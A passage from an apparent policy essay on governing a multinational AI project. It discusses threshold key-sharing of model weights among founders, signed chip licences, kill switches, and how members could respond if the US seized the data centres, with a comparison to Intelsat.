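3. Any six founders can combine their values to reconstruct the polynomial and read off the key. Five values reveal nothing about it, because every possible key would still fit them.

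Threshold control already works for other purposes. Five of seven volunteers can together unlock the backup of the internet's root key, and nine members of Arbitrum's council can change its software. Forethought's split weights and kill switches are so far only designs.

A model's weights would be harder to protect than the root key. ICANN normally uses that key about four times a year, in front of witnesses, whereas a popular AI model runs continuously on a huge number of chips. The founders would have to approve decrypting the weights before the model could run, and whoever controlled the machines might then be able to copy the weights.

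Building the approval into the chips could reduce this risk. A chip could decrypt the weights only internally and require a new licence from six founders every week. It could also reject any version of the model that they had not signed, so nobody could secretly replace it. A signature would prove which version was running but not that it was safe. The founders would still approve a model trained to favour one government if they had not noticed the bias.

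A kill switch that any one founder can use alone has the opposite weakness. If each of the nine founders had an independent 2 percent chance of using it without good reason in a given year, the chance that at least one would do so would be about 17 percent. Requiring several founders to agree would prevent most false alarms but give a country that had seized the project more time.

### If the host refuses

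If the project succeeded and the US government then took over the data centres on its territory during a military crisis, the other members could respond in several ways.

| Safeguard | What the others could do | Why it might fail |
|---|---|---|
| Votes | Refuse consent to major decisions | The US can block enforcement and ignore the result |
| Split weights | Withhold their parts of the key | The US may already have a decrypted copy |
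| Kill switches | Shut down the American data centres | The US could disconnect or remove the switches |
| Chips that need a licence | Stop renewing it | Engineers might get round the lock, given time |
| Data centres abroad | Keep or switch off the other half | The American half could still run the model |
| Supply of chips and machines | Stop deliveries | Chips already installed keep working |
| Professional bodies and insurers | Refuse to certify or insure the model's use | The army does not need their approval |

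A chip licence seems more promising than a kill switch because a licensed chip stops working unless its licence is renewed. The host can defeat a kill switch just by blocking a signal, but blocking communication with a licensed chip would also block its next licence. The protection would last only until the host broke the lock or replaced the chips, but even a few weeks might leave time to negotiate.

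Allies' control over the supply of chips gives them more influence before a crisis than during one. Stead and Hobbs report in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* that TSMC makes around 90 percent of the world's most advanced semiconductors, and that the American companies Amazon, Microsoft and Google control more than two-thirds of the world's computing capacity for AI. A halt in chip deliveries would hurt the US over several years, but it could do little about a model that was already running. If Taiwan were left out of the founding group, the country with the most important chip factories would have no founder's vote and no part of the key.

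A host government in Europe or Asia could also refuse to comply and seize the data centres on its territory, so the US would have reason to worry about putting half of the project abroad. The danger is greatest with the US because it would have the largest share of the machines and probably the companies that know how to run them.

Intelsat's members were better protected against an uncooperative host than members of a joint AI project based in the US would be. The US controlled the rockets and managed the satellites, but an international call needs a working ground station at each end. If the US had seized the network, other countries could have closed their stations, and the satellites would have lost much of their value. The US government could keep using an AI model in an American data centre even if every other member left.
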